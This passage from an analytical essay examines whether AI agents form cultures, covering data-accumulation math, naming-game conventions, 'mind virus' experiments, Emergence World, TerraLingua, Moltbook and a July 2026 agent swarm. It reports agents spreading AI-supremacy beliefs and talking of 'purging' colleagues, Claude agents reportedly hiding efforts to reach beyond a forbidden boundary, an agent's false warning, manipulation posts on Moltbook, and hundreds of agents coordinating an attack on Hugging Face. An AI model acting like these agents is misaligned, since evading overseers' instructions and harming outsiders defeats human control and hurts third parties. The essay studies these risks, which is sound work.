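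In that experiment, each generation's text replaced the one before. Developers don't have to work this way, because they can keep the old human text and add to it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 how much this helps. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate instead, the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third adds a ninth, and so on:

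1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first generation, however long the process runs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that accumulating data prevented collapse in experiments with small language models. Total collapse is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep human-written text.

Keeping old text protects old expressions but does less for new ones. People will keep coining words and changing their minds about what is fair. If machines write most of the new text, later models will learn about these changes mainly from machine-written accounts, which may understate the anger behind them. A model could then avoid collapse and still reflect what people cared about in 2020 better than what they care about now.

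People also filter what machines write, for example by posting the answers they like and ignoring the rest. This can keep out nonsense, but it can also make whatever users prefer more common. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and users see two at a time and keep a flattering one whenever they can. Then 75% of the answers they keep are flattering. If developers train the next model only on those answers and users choose in the same way, the share rises to 94%, and to more than 99% after another round. The rise would be slower if developers mixed in other text or if users disagreed about flattery, as they did in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

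*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests studying training on human feedback as cultural selection that acts on AI. The model learns only from the answers people chose, so if they would have preferred less flattery after thinking it over, the training data won't include that preference.

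## Experiments on conventions and beliefs among AI agents

Most of the machine copying described so far ended with a person reading the result. AI agents can also learn from each other when nobody is reading, and some already work in teams. If they form norms that nobody gave them, they could develop a culture that people neither create nor pass on.

Students who share a house often have a rule about shoes. One student starts leaving hers at the door, her housemates copy her, and three years later residents who never met her are telling visitors to take their shoes off. It's reasonable to call this rule culture because it arose among the residents, spread from one to another, outlasted the person who started it and didn't appear in the house next door. Both houses also go quiet at night, but we wouldn't call that a house custom, because people everywhere sleep.

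The same four signs can identify a culture among AI agents, though the comparison with the house next door needs more care. Agents that run on the same model have the same training, so they may share a behavior without having learned it from each other. A norm belongs to a group of agents only if another group with the same model and instructions could easily have ended up with a different one.

### Agreeing on a letter

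The cleanest evidence comes from a guessing game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in May 2025. The researchers formed groups of 24 copies of an LLM and repeatedly picked two at random to each name a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see what had happened in its last five meetings. Its instructions described a two-player game and never mentioned a group, and there was no reward for agreement across the whole group.

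The groups agreed anyway. At first several letters were about equally common, then one became more common until every agent gave it every time. With three of the four models, this happened by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet. Human groups do much the same. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which pairs of people tried to give the same name to a face. One name took over when anyone could meet anyone, but local names could persist when people met only a few others.

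Different groups of agents settled on different letters, but some letters won more often than expected by chance. Part of the reason is that single agents already preferred A, which every group chose when it was on the list. But some letters were also more likely to win in groups whose members showed no preference at the start, an effect that Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

They traced this bias in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Before its first meeting, an agent running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. After two meetings, it usually chose whatever letter its last partner had used, but it did so more readily if that letter was M:

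| The agent's first two meetings | Chose the last partner's letter when it was M | Chose the last partner's letter when it was Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, then mismatch | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Match, then mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Mismatch, then match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Match, then match | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The averages are 94.6% for M and 81.9% for Q. If these histories are all equally likely, half of the agents last met a partner who used M, and the share choosing M in the third meeting is:

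0.5 × 0.946 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.819) ≈ 0.56

An agent is then slightly more likely to meet a partner who uses M, so M gets more matches and its lead grows. A developer who tested one fresh agent would not have detected this. Baronchelli reports that in later work, changing the number of agents could strengthen a bias, create one, or reverse the preference single agents had.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always gave the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% of a Llama 3 population (one agent in 48) to 67% of a Llama 2 population. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. Groups running on Llama 3.1 sometimes dropped the weaker letter without any added agents. A convention among agents can therefore be very fragile, and someone who controls a few agents might be able to choose it for the rest.

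The winning letters arose in the group, spread through it and differed between groups. Whether they would outlast their inventors is less certain, because the same agents played throughout. The Llama 3.1 figures suggest that they might. Imagine a newcomer joining a group that has settled on M. It chooses M in its first meeting 50.8% of the time and then repeats it with probability 0.990. Otherwise it chooses Q, fails to match, and switches to M with probability 0.951. The chance that it uses M in its second meeting is:

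0.508 × 0.990 + 0.492 × 0.951 ≈ 0.97

If agents left one at a time, the convention could probably survive the departure of every founder.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suggest that the agents may only have been reproducing what social scientists have written about such games. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many also predicted that everyone would end up agreeing. They also point to a rule in the simulation's code that, after a successful match, limits an agent's options to the matched name, which makes further matches likely. They grant that prior knowledge can affect how people play too, since economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than others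 do.

Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that if agents had stuck with their first successful letter, as the textbook advice recommends, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. A minority also could not have changed the letter a group had settled on. When the researchers asked the models how many players were involved, the models always answered two, so the agents were apparently not aiming for agreement across a population. Textbook advice also would not explain a preference for M over Q.

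The reply is convincing about the letters. But the experimenters supplied the reason to agree by awarding points for it, and nobody is better or worse off if a group settles on M. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying norms about gender and race next. The experiment shows that agents can form a convention, but it doesn't show that they can form values.

### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

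Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that do carry values. They call an idea a "mind virus" if it leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on. In their first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers instructed one agent to hold a belief and spread it by messaging the others, who had ordinary instructions to write code. The fairly harmless beliefs were that whales need protection and that the welfare of AI systems matters morally. The harmful ones were that a particular country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate humans. An agent counted as converted only if its own notes at the end clearly argued for the belief.

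The harmless beliefs spread more widely than the harmful ones. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted harmful beliefs often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who hadn't, though they rarely did anything seriously harmful. When the first agent could reach only one colleague, who had to pass the idea on to the rest, it usually spread no further.

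In one run, a team of Claude Haiku agents became so committed to helping whales that they began writing software to translate whale sounds. They also planned to contact marine biologists, although they had no email. Most people would be happy to see whales protected, so this may seem harmless, but it would have been a problem for anyone who needed the original code.

The second experiment tested whether an idea could keep spreading after the agent that started it was gone. Two agents exchanged messages, then both lost their memory of the conversation and kept only their files. The newly converted agent then met another agent, and the chain continued for up to ten meetings. This setup imitates large, loose networks such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

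Some beliefs lasted to the end, while others kept spreading but changed in content. An appeal for AI rights stopped mentioning rights and became a promise to treat the next mind as real. A message about American dominance became a technical note about the type of computer system the agents ran on. In both cases, the later versions spread about as well as the earlier ones and were easier for the next agent to accept. These ideas became blander as the agents passed them on, much as disgust gave way to hope in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, whereas someone worried about alien cultures might expect them to become stranger.

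A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them. Some warned agents even persuaded the agent carrying the idea to delete it from its files. Agents were also less susceptible when they had a task to do or believed the messages came from a social network. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on messages even when the researchers wrote them into its instructions. But capability was a poor predictor of susceptibility, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that asked agents to carry out an action. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

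If a one-paragraph warning can do for agents what decades of campaigning did against foot-binding, developers can correct their agents very easily, but they have to know what to warn against. The warning works on an idea that comes with a demand to pass it on, and it might do nothing about a norm that develops slowly through ordinary cooperation.

The ideas in these experiments spread and sometimes outlasted their first host, but the researchers had planted them. In the naming game, conventions arose among the agents themselves, but nobody tested them on a new generation.

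### Consciousness, resonance and "spiritual bliss"

Whatever belief the messages were spreading, the same themes kept appearing in them, seemingly unprompted: consciousness, memory that survives deletion, resonance, and agents as "nodes" in some larger whole. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this recurring style a "viral persona". Readers could easily take it for the beginnings of a religion.

The researchers looked for the origin of the mystical language by comparing messages that had spread well with new messages that an LLM had written and no agent had yet passed on. Consciousness or persistence came up in 99% of the successful messages and 96% of the new ones, and resonance came up in 22% and 29%. So the mystical language came from the LLM that wrote the messages, and not from agents gradually discovering that it spreads. Nearly all the other models the researchers tried also produced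 it. The wording of the request had an effect too, because only 53% of the new messages mentioned consciousness or persistence when the researchers removed hints about memory loss from it.

The style still had some effect. On average, harmful messages spread less well after the researchers rewrote them in plain language, although a few plain versions spread well. Models appear to associate the original style with spreading ideas, possibly because people have written so many stories that combine the two, but Papadopoulos and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

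Anthropic had earlier reported a similar pattern in conversations between copies of Claude that had no message to spread. Its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, a safety report published with the models, called the pattern "spiritual bliss". Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that these conversations also dealt heavily with consciousness and resonance.

When copies of one model keep returning to the same theme in conversation, the theme reflects a tendency each copy already has more than a convention the group formed. It is an attractor, in the sense that Perez and colleagues use for telephone games. It would become evidence of culture if some groups of Claude agents ended in expressions of bliss and others, with the same instructions, settled on something quite different and taught it to newcomers.

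An attractor can still matter to people. If a million agents run on one model and all have the same tendencies, those tendencies won't cancel out, and no neighbouring group will behave differently. Their influence would be more uniform than that of any human culture so far, even if "culture" is the wrong word for what they share.

### Ten agents in each of eight worlds

In September 2026, the New York company Emergence released *Emergence World 2*, a study that started ten agents in each of eight simulated worlds. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth ran on a mixture. According to the newspaper La Nación, the agents had 16 days, more than 120 tools, real news, weather copied from New York and a central bank. The agents in the world running on Grok 4.3 died out on the fourth day.

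Individual agents coined expressions unprompted, and others picked them up. In the Claude world, "name-first" came to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it, and agents used it 1,065 times. In the GPT world, a "clean null" meant the confirmed absence of a signal, which could itself count as evidence. Agents in the mixed world settled disputes with a "cold read", or independent check. The phrase "ledger remembers who", a reminder that past conduct stays on record, appeared nearly 5,000 times in the Mistral world.

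Many messages became hard to follow. The news site The Insider gives lower figures than La Nación in The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, its account of the company's full report:

| World | Opaque messages, La Nación | Opaque messages, The Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Nearly 55% | 40% |
| GPT | About 50% | 35% |
| Claude | Over 40% | 30% |
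| DeepSeek | Up to 20% | No figure |
| Qwen and Mistral | Almost always under 5% | No figure |

La Nación describes shares that rose during the run, so its numbers may be peaks, while The Insider's may cover the whole period. The two also differ on who found the messages opaque. La Nación says the researchers couldn't understand them, while The Insider says other LLMs rated them on whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning.

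If The Insider is right, the figures don't measure how often people failed to understand the messages. A model might follow jargon that would confuse most people, or might mark a phrase as opaque because it hadn't seen the agents explain it earlier. One Claude agent wrote about a paper that had eaten three cold hands and become more honest each time. "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the paper had probably improved over three reviews. The Insider cites a linguist who compared the messages to both James Joyce's writing and professional jargon.

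The headline of Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) overstates the evidence. Baronchelli writes that the study shows neither an entirely new language nor deliberate hiding. The Insider adds that the company warns in its own report against treating jargon as proof of concealment. But Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, believes some agents did hide things. He told La Nación that agents in the Claude world wanted to reach the world outside the simulation, which the researchers had forbidden. They stopped using the word "contact" and, he says, continued the effort in code. In Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026), he says the company doesn't know exactly why the agents communicate as they do.

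If the logs support the story about "contact", it matters more than all the slang, because agents would have worked together on something people had told them not to do. For now, the story is mostly Emergence's interpretation. The company also promotes a technology that would make agents prove mathematically that an action is safe, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

The meanings that people could recover are surprisingly respectable. Owning one's claims, checking results independently and remembering who did what are the habits of a well-run laboratory. The language became harder for people to read, but many of the norms it expressed were still ones people would endorse. Press reports tended to merge two worries, that people could lose the ability to supervise a culture and that its values could become objectionable. The first could happen before the second, and people would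 then have trouble noticing if the values changed.

It is harder to tell whether the worlds developed different cultures, because each one ran only once, as Baronchelli notes, and seven of them ran on different models. "Name-first" may be particular to one group of Claude agents, or any ten Claude agents might come up with it. Qwen and DeepSeek agents were the most cautious savers in their own worlds, and they remained cautious in the mixed world, where they lived among agents running on other models. This favours the model as the explanation, at least for habits about money. Sixteen days, starting with ten agents, is also a short time in which to see which habits outlast the agents that invented them.

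### Generations in TerraLingua

In TerraLingua, which the technology company Cognizant built, agents with limited lifespans move around a grid, collect energy to stay alive and talk to those nearby. They can also leave written notes, called artifacts, that later agents may find. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes controlled runs in which many agents left farewell messages. One agent ordered everyone to report to a particular square, and others answered with a manifesto against mandates. Another agent posted a false warning to collect food without competition.

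Cognizant opened a public version of TerraLingua in late July 2026. Its *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes a family of agents that devoted itself to poetry. The founder had a name but no personality instructions. Over about 28 generations, its descendants wrote nearly 6,000 poems and adopted the motto "ALL ARE POETS". A rival family rejected this way of life and focused on reproduction.

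This is the best candidate so far for a culture among agents. The habit began with one agent, passed to others and continued long after its founder died, while another family in the same world lived differently. If both families ran on the same model, their histories would probably explain the difference better than their training. But Cognizant chose this story from thousands of interactions a day, and nobody has restarted the world to check whether the poets would reappear. A name alone can also strongly influence a language model's output.

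Another family line, which Cognizant traced through 117 generations, developed fixed times for reproduction and compulsory quotas. Selection may have helped these norms spread, because agents that reproduce leave more descendants to read and repeat what they wrote. A norm in favour of breeding can therefore spread whether or not it benefits anyone. Human welfare plays no part in this process, as in the toy model when machines do all the copying, although these agents can starve.

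But the two most widely read artifacts in the breeding culture opposed that culture. Agents called for equality, refused to mate under coercion and, in one case, drew up a consent agreement between four parties. This resistance is more likely to come from the models' training on human writing, which contains many objections to forced reproduction, than from selection for offspring.

In a third case, Cognizant's staff planted a mock scripture with six commandments about how to rank well with language models. Only eight agents read the original, but later generations expanded it into more than 2,550 rules. A faction of 675 "Destroyers" then deleted 98.6% of the text. What survived advised agents to tell the truth, show their work and respect consent, and left humans in charge of knowledge. Cognizant presents this as an ethical framework that the population of agents built. It could also be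 the advice that these models would give anyone who asked how to behave.

### Borrowed themes

Most of what these agents produced has an obvious human precedent. People have long left last messages, scratched their names on walls and written manifestos against tyrants, and science fiction has many machines that demand liberation. The set-ups also encouraged particular behaviour. Cognizant writes that nobody designed the behaviours in TerraLingua. That is true of the details, but the agents knew that they would die and had somewhere to leave a note, so their last messages are unsurprising. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, which describes the company's first study, lists coalitions, changing constitutions and drift among the things that short tests miss and long simulations can reveal.

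This deflationary reading explains the content of the agents' norms very well. It doesn't show that the agents lack culture, because human cultures also borrow heavily. A town's carnival may take its masks from one place and its music from another and still belong to the town. Agents have a culture to the extent that their behaviour depends on what earlier agents in their group happened to do. The choice of letters in the naming game clearly depends on this history, and the behaviour of TerraLingua's poets probably does to some extent. For weightier matters, such as judgements about what is good or forbidden, no experiment has separated the effects of the group's history from those of the model's training and the experimenters' design.

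The deflationary reading is only partly reassuring about human concerns. If agents build their norms from human material, the norms will often be recognisable, and the reformers in TerraLingua argued for equality and consent. But human writing also describes quotas, purges and master races, and agents in these experiments adopted versions of all three. Their circumstances seem to have influenced which parts they used. Agents rewarded for producing offspring will draw on different parts of the human record from agents rewarded for accurate work. The people who design these worlds set the rewards, often for purposes other than shaping the agents' norms.

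Researchers could separate these influences at moderate cost by starting 20 copies of the Claude world with identical instructions and replacing one agent in each copy every day. If "name-first" appeared in all 20, it would come from the model. If it appeared in only three, and newcomers there still used it after all the original agents had been replaced, it would be a convention of those groups. Researchers could then keep the model the same and change what the agents have to do to survive, which would show how much of a group's morality comes from the rules of its world.

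## Cultures among AI agents in open settings

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has been far larger than any of those experiments, and its agents belong to thousands of people who weren't working together. But nobody can restart it 20 times to see which customs come back.

### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum in the style of Reddit, with posts, comments, upvotes and topic forums called "submolts". Only AI agents were supposed to take part. A person sets up an agent, usually with a program called OpenClaw, and registers it on the forum. The owner chooses the language model and can edit SOUL.md, a file that describes the agent's personality. After that, the agent can run without help. A "heartbeat" wakes it at intervals of four hours or more to browse the forum and decide whether to post. The owner can also tell it what to post at any time.

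Estimates of Moltbook's size vary with what people count. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports more than 150,000 registrations in the first 72 hours and a later claim of 1.5 million agents. Security researchers at Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind that claim, or 88 agents per person. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports about 2.6 million registered agents. Far fewer were active. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports 27,269 agents observed in the first nine days. Ning Li found 55,932 in fourteen days, of which 9,838 had posted at least five times.

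Wiz had also found the site's database unsecured, and Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours in early February. The number of agents posting each day peaked early, then settled at a lower level. Three-quarters of the agents that had at first seemed to run on their own disappeared from Ning Li's data. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who ran the "mind virus" experiments, examined an archive of 1.4 million posts up to 18 March. About half of the posts mentioned a single crypto token that spammers were promoting.

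### A lobster god and 137,485 posts

Agents on Moltbook had a religion, Crustafarianism, within days. Its imagery comes from lobsters, which shed their shells as they grow. Zhang and colleagues describe its five tenets, a lobster god named Lorb and a doctrine that treats consciousness as a kind of moulting. Backups of SOUL.md preserve an agent's memory, which gives the faith something like an afterlife. Zhang and colleagues also counted 50 forums about religion. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) sorted posts into 118 topics, one of which was marked by phrases such as "eternal prompt" and "amen". Another included "church", "covenant" and "corrigibility", AI researchers' word for a machine's willingness to let people correct it.

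Sorting posts by topic can show that a theme is common, but not how many agents care about it. In the same data, one persona's appeal for help with its dream appeared 413 times and filled four clusters.

The agents were also much friendlier to people than the headlines suggested. Zhang and colleagues searched 137,485 posts for keywords and classed 13,644 (9.92%) as pro-human and 646 (0.47%) as anti-human, a ratio of 21 to 1. Roughly 90% matched neither list. A keyword search can't distinguish threats from jokes, and the researchers note that much of the anti-human material was satirical. Developers train chatbots to be considerate towards people, so these models might have written friendly posts anywhere. The ratio is therefore reassuring about the models, but it isn't evidence that the agents formed a norm of friendliness among themselves.

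The most popular posts were less friendly. One called "NUCLEAR WAR" had 730,718 upvotes, and the next three urged agents to awaken or seek autonomy. Posts that Zhang and colleagues flagged as attacks, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, scored 309 on average, compared with 51 for ordinary posts. If upvotes measured approval, selection on Moltbook would have favoured hostile posts, even though few agents wrote them.

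But the top score is about 27 times the number of agents in the study, and one agent had publicly described a flaw in the voting system that allowed cheating. The top four posts also received more than half of the points counted in the average for attacks, so a typical attack scored much lower than that average. Only 4.9% of replies to attacks went along with them, while 7.5% warned about the attack or reported it, and 17% treated it as a philosophical question.

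Zhang and colleagues conclude that Moltbook produced an "illusion of sociality". Their own data support both readings:

| What resembled a society | What the interactions were like |
|---|---|
| Agents created 3,790 forums in nine days | 47.3% of the forums died within an hour |
| The median wait for a first comment was 16 seconds | 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post, and no thread went deeper than four levels |
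| 148,273 pairs of agents interacted | In 4.1% of the pairs, each agent replied to the other |
| 29.2% of posts used words such as "consciousness" or "autonomy" | The quarter of agents that used such words most interacted with 38% fewer others than the next quarter did |

Depth and reciprocity measure conversation. Discussions on Reddit often go more than ten levels deep, so by that standard agents on Moltbook posted announcements but hardly conversed. Some of this is due to the heartbeat, the schedule on which agents wake. If two agents each wake every four hours, an exchange of ten messages takes 16 to 20 hours, and by then newer posts have filled the feed. The schedule also explains the quick first comments, which don't show that agents were eager to reply. Among 10,000 agents on a four-hour cycle, one wakes about every 1.4 seconds. Spam distorts the figures too, since according to Ning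 Li, four accounts produced about 32% of all comments until Moltbook intervened.

Ideas can also spread without conversation. Readers pick up ideas from novelists they never talk to, so an agent could in principle have become a Crustafarian without replying to anyone. To find out whether agents picked up ideas from each other, researchers have to look at what the agents wrote afterwards.

### Did the agents change one another?

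Li, Li and Zhou did this by converting each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then looked for socialisation, which they define as a lasting change in an agent's behaviour that comes from taking part in the society.

The researchers compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts, using agents that had written at least ten. Most agents changed modestly, and the most active changed least. Agents changed in unrelated directions and were as likely to move away from the average Moltbook post as towards it. If agents had commonly started to sound like those around them, as newcomers to an office usually do, this test would have detected it.

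Li, Li and Zhou also tested whether upvotes influenced what agents posted. For each block of ten posts by an agent, they checked whether its next ten were closer to the three that had scored best and further from the three that had scored worst. They then randomly shuffled the scores and repeated the calculation. The real scores gave nearly the same results as the shuffled ones, so the agents apparently weren't learning from what others liked.

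The most direct test used comments. Whenever an agent commented on a post, the researchers took up to 20 of its own posts from before and after the comment and calculated:

influence = similarity of later posts to the target − similarity of earlier posts to the target

A big news story could make everyone's posts more alike, so they repeated the calculation for same-day posts that the agent hadn't commented on. Both sets of results were centred on zero, so commenting on a post had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote next.

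No lasting leaders emerged either. A few agents were especially influential each day, but they were different agents on different days. When the researchers asked in posts which users were influential, the agents didn't agree and sometimes referred to things that didn't exist.

This is strong evidence that most Moltbook agents weren't absorbing a shared culture, but weaker evidence that none were converted. Suppose one comment in 100 converted an agent and made its later posts more similar to the target by 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average would rise by only 0.003, which would be very hard to detect. Embeddings also capture topic better than opinion. "Humans deserve our loyalty" and "humans don't deserve our loyalty" would have similar embeddings, so an agent could reverse its view without much change in the embeddings of its posts.

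Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for rare conversions more directly. After removing the token spam, they searched the archive for language typical of self-spreading ideas, such as demands that readers repost a message or rewrite their SOUL.md. They found several attempts but concluded that probably none had succeeded. They also found that a single agent was responsible for most of the Crustafarian posts. Their search would miss a custom that spread because agents liked it, without any demand to pass it on. But the tests by Li, Li and Zhou should have detected such a custom if it had become widespread.

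In its first nine days, Crustafarianism's forum had 51 subscribers and 153 posts. The concentration of posts in one agent doesn't by itself rule out Crustafarianism as a culture, because a religion can start with one preacher. That depends on whether others would have kept it going after that agent stopped, and there is no good evidence that they would have.

The agents' memory may explain part of this inertia. In the controlled experiments, agents that had saved an idea in an ordinary file instead of SOUL.md usually didn't mention it at their next meeting. A Moltbook agent could read a sermon, write a thoughtful reply and run again four hours later with nothing about the sermon in its instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private imitation of Moltbook and tried to develop messages that would spread through it. Each repost diluted the original message with unrelated material,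 and the messages spread moderately only when the researchers added an ordinary computer virus.

Moltbook's agents may have failed to form a culture partly because of how people built the agents and the site. If developers give agents better memories, the February 2026 results may no longer apply.

### Who was really posting?

A post that an agent wrote on its own looks the same as one that its owner dictated. For a time, anyone could post as any agent because the system was exposed, according to a 404 Media investigation that Ning Li cites. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

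Owners can also influence agents without dictating their posts. If an owner writes "you are a prophet" in SOUL.md, the agent will preach without further prompting, even while the owner is away. Moltbook also supplied a file of suggestions for new agents, and posts that followed them got 4.9 times as much engagement as others. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Agents can post at any hour, so this suggests that many of them were posting while their owners were at their computers.

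Ning Li tried to separate the two by timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it will do so whenever they feel like it. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose two agents each post every 4 hours on average. One, with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours, has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.16. The other, with gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 12 hours, 30 minutes and 7.2 hours, has a CoV of about 1.2. Ning Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

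When Moltbook came back after its shutdown in February, owners had to log their agents in again by hand. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted were irregular posters, a much larger share than usual. This shows that irregular posting is associated with an attentive owner, but not that the owner decided what the agent would say.

The measure can also misclassify agents in both directions. An agent may wake on schedule and choose not to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, its CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the times it wakes would have a CoV of 0.71 and would not be classed as autonomous, even though no human had intervened. Only agents that post more than three-quarters of the times they wake would qualify, so 15.3% may be too low.

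A single interruption can have an even larger effect. If an agent posts every four hours but its owner shuts the laptop for one weekend, the record might show 19 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. The CoV would then be 1.45, and the agent would be classed as human-influenced. The prophet whose owner is on holiday would be classed as autonomous.

Ning Li also traced six viral phenomena to the first agents that posted about them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Crustafarianism's originator posted irregularly. From this, *The Moltbook Illusion* concludes that people drove the viral stories "overwhelmingly". But only 15.3% of the classified agents were autonomous in the first place. If the six originators had been picked at random from the classified agents, the chance that none was autonomous would be:

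0.847⁶ ≈ 0.37

The result is therefore roughly what one would expect if human prompting had no particular connection to going viral. It does show that these stories are not proof of what agents do when left alone. It is still unclear whether a person suggested the lobster religion or an agent came up with it while its owner was asleep.

Researchers could settle much of this with better records. For each post, they would need the instructions the agent had received, the version of SOUL.md it was running on, and the posts it had read. They could then pick out the posts that no person had requested. They could also check whether Crustafarian ideas entered an agent's files after it read Crustafarian posts or had been there since its owner set it up.

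Moltbook could go further by running an experiment, as social media companies often do. It could show Crustafarian posts to a random half of new agents, hide them from the other half, and compare how many in each group were writing about Lorb a month later. Because the groups would be random, owners' instructions should be about the same in both, and any lasting difference would have to come from what the agents read.

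### From shared habits to shared values

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test shared messages on an unauthorised board, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers who studied some 70,000 of the messages found agents recruiting each other, assigning tasks and sacrificing themselves for the group, according to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026). *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous* (Pillay, 2026), published in TIME that September, treated this "swarm" as a sign that AI systems could develop their own cultures, a risk that researchers were only beginning to confront.

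The July agents influenced one another, which the agents on Moltbook mostly failed to do. They built on each other's discoveries and, Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports, called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm". But the article also gives a reason to doubt that they invented their teamwork. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has explained that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other and encourages them to reach goals together. Another 1,200 copies might well have organised themselves in a similar way. By the test for a machine culture, the general habit of cooperating would then come from training, although the group may have added conventions of its own.

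In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares a swarm to a colony of bees, which work for the good of the hive and may be better understood as a single mind. The comparison fits the training explanation well, since bees inherit much of their division of labour. If the agents were more like one mind, their messages would resemble notes to oneself, and "culture" would be the wrong word for what they shared. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* similarly argues that the agents had organisation but no culture, collective identity or sense of history, and that organisation is enough to cause trouble.

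Self-sacrifice is the best candidate for a value. One agent's log, quoted by Axios, contains the phrase "Sacrifice rational." The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold such moments as stories of brave comrades dying. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects that there is no evidence the agents felt anything or understood mortality. That is a good reason to distrust the story of heroism, but a value system requires only connected judgements that guide action, not feelings.

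The phrase "sacrifice rational" sounds more like a calculation about how to finish a task than a value. A ship's crew may share tools and take turns on watch because the ship sails better that way, and stop as soon as they are ashore. We would say they valued fairness if they still took turns when it slowed them down, objected when someone skipped a turn, and treated passengers fairly too. Researchers could test whether the agents had values in this sense by giving a similar group a task where helping a fellow agent makes success less likely. They could also check whether the agents criticise one that refuses to help, and whether they treat people outside the group with the same consideration.

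In July, hundreds of agents attacked an outside company together, sharing what they knew and giving things up for each other. Most people would approve of that behavior between colleagues. Whatever norms the agents had about how to treat each other, they had no shared rule against harming outsiders that was strong enough to stop them.

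## The objection that values change without AI

People have often changed their minds about whom they may harm, and until recently machines played no part in those changes. Robin Hanson objects that if human values have already changed enormously and would keep changing without AI, then people who fear what AI will do to values mostly fear the future.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, starts from three assumptions. Humans are culturally very flexible, as anthropologists have shown in detail. Cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. And that pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. Hanson concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and habits, even if all of them are human. He calls these descendants "unaligned",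 borrowing the word from AI research. If the change comes soon enough, people alive today will have to share the world with them and will be the weaker side.

Hanson then compares this future with the one that frightens people most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. That AI would come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, but he questions whether this difference matters so much. The AI would also change faster than he finds plausible, and be less likely than a whole world of newcomers to respect the property of people it had overtaken. In the human version, older minds might retire and live off their investments, but he thinks nobody could count on that if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's rate.

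Finally, Hanson argues that most people have always feared change and would probably have voted against most of it if they had seen it coming. He gives the example of nuclear energy, a future the public thought it could picture vividly and rejected. ChatGPT gave people another such glimpse of the future. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he attributes the tendency to treat AIs as outsiders to prejudice against metal minds and to a fear of change made worse by ignorance.

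This part is the weakest, because someone can have a bad reason for a fear and still be right about the danger. It also doesn't describe everyone who is afraid. One reader commented on Hanson's post that he and his friends generally welcome new technology but still think superhuman AI could end the human race.

### Two measured changes

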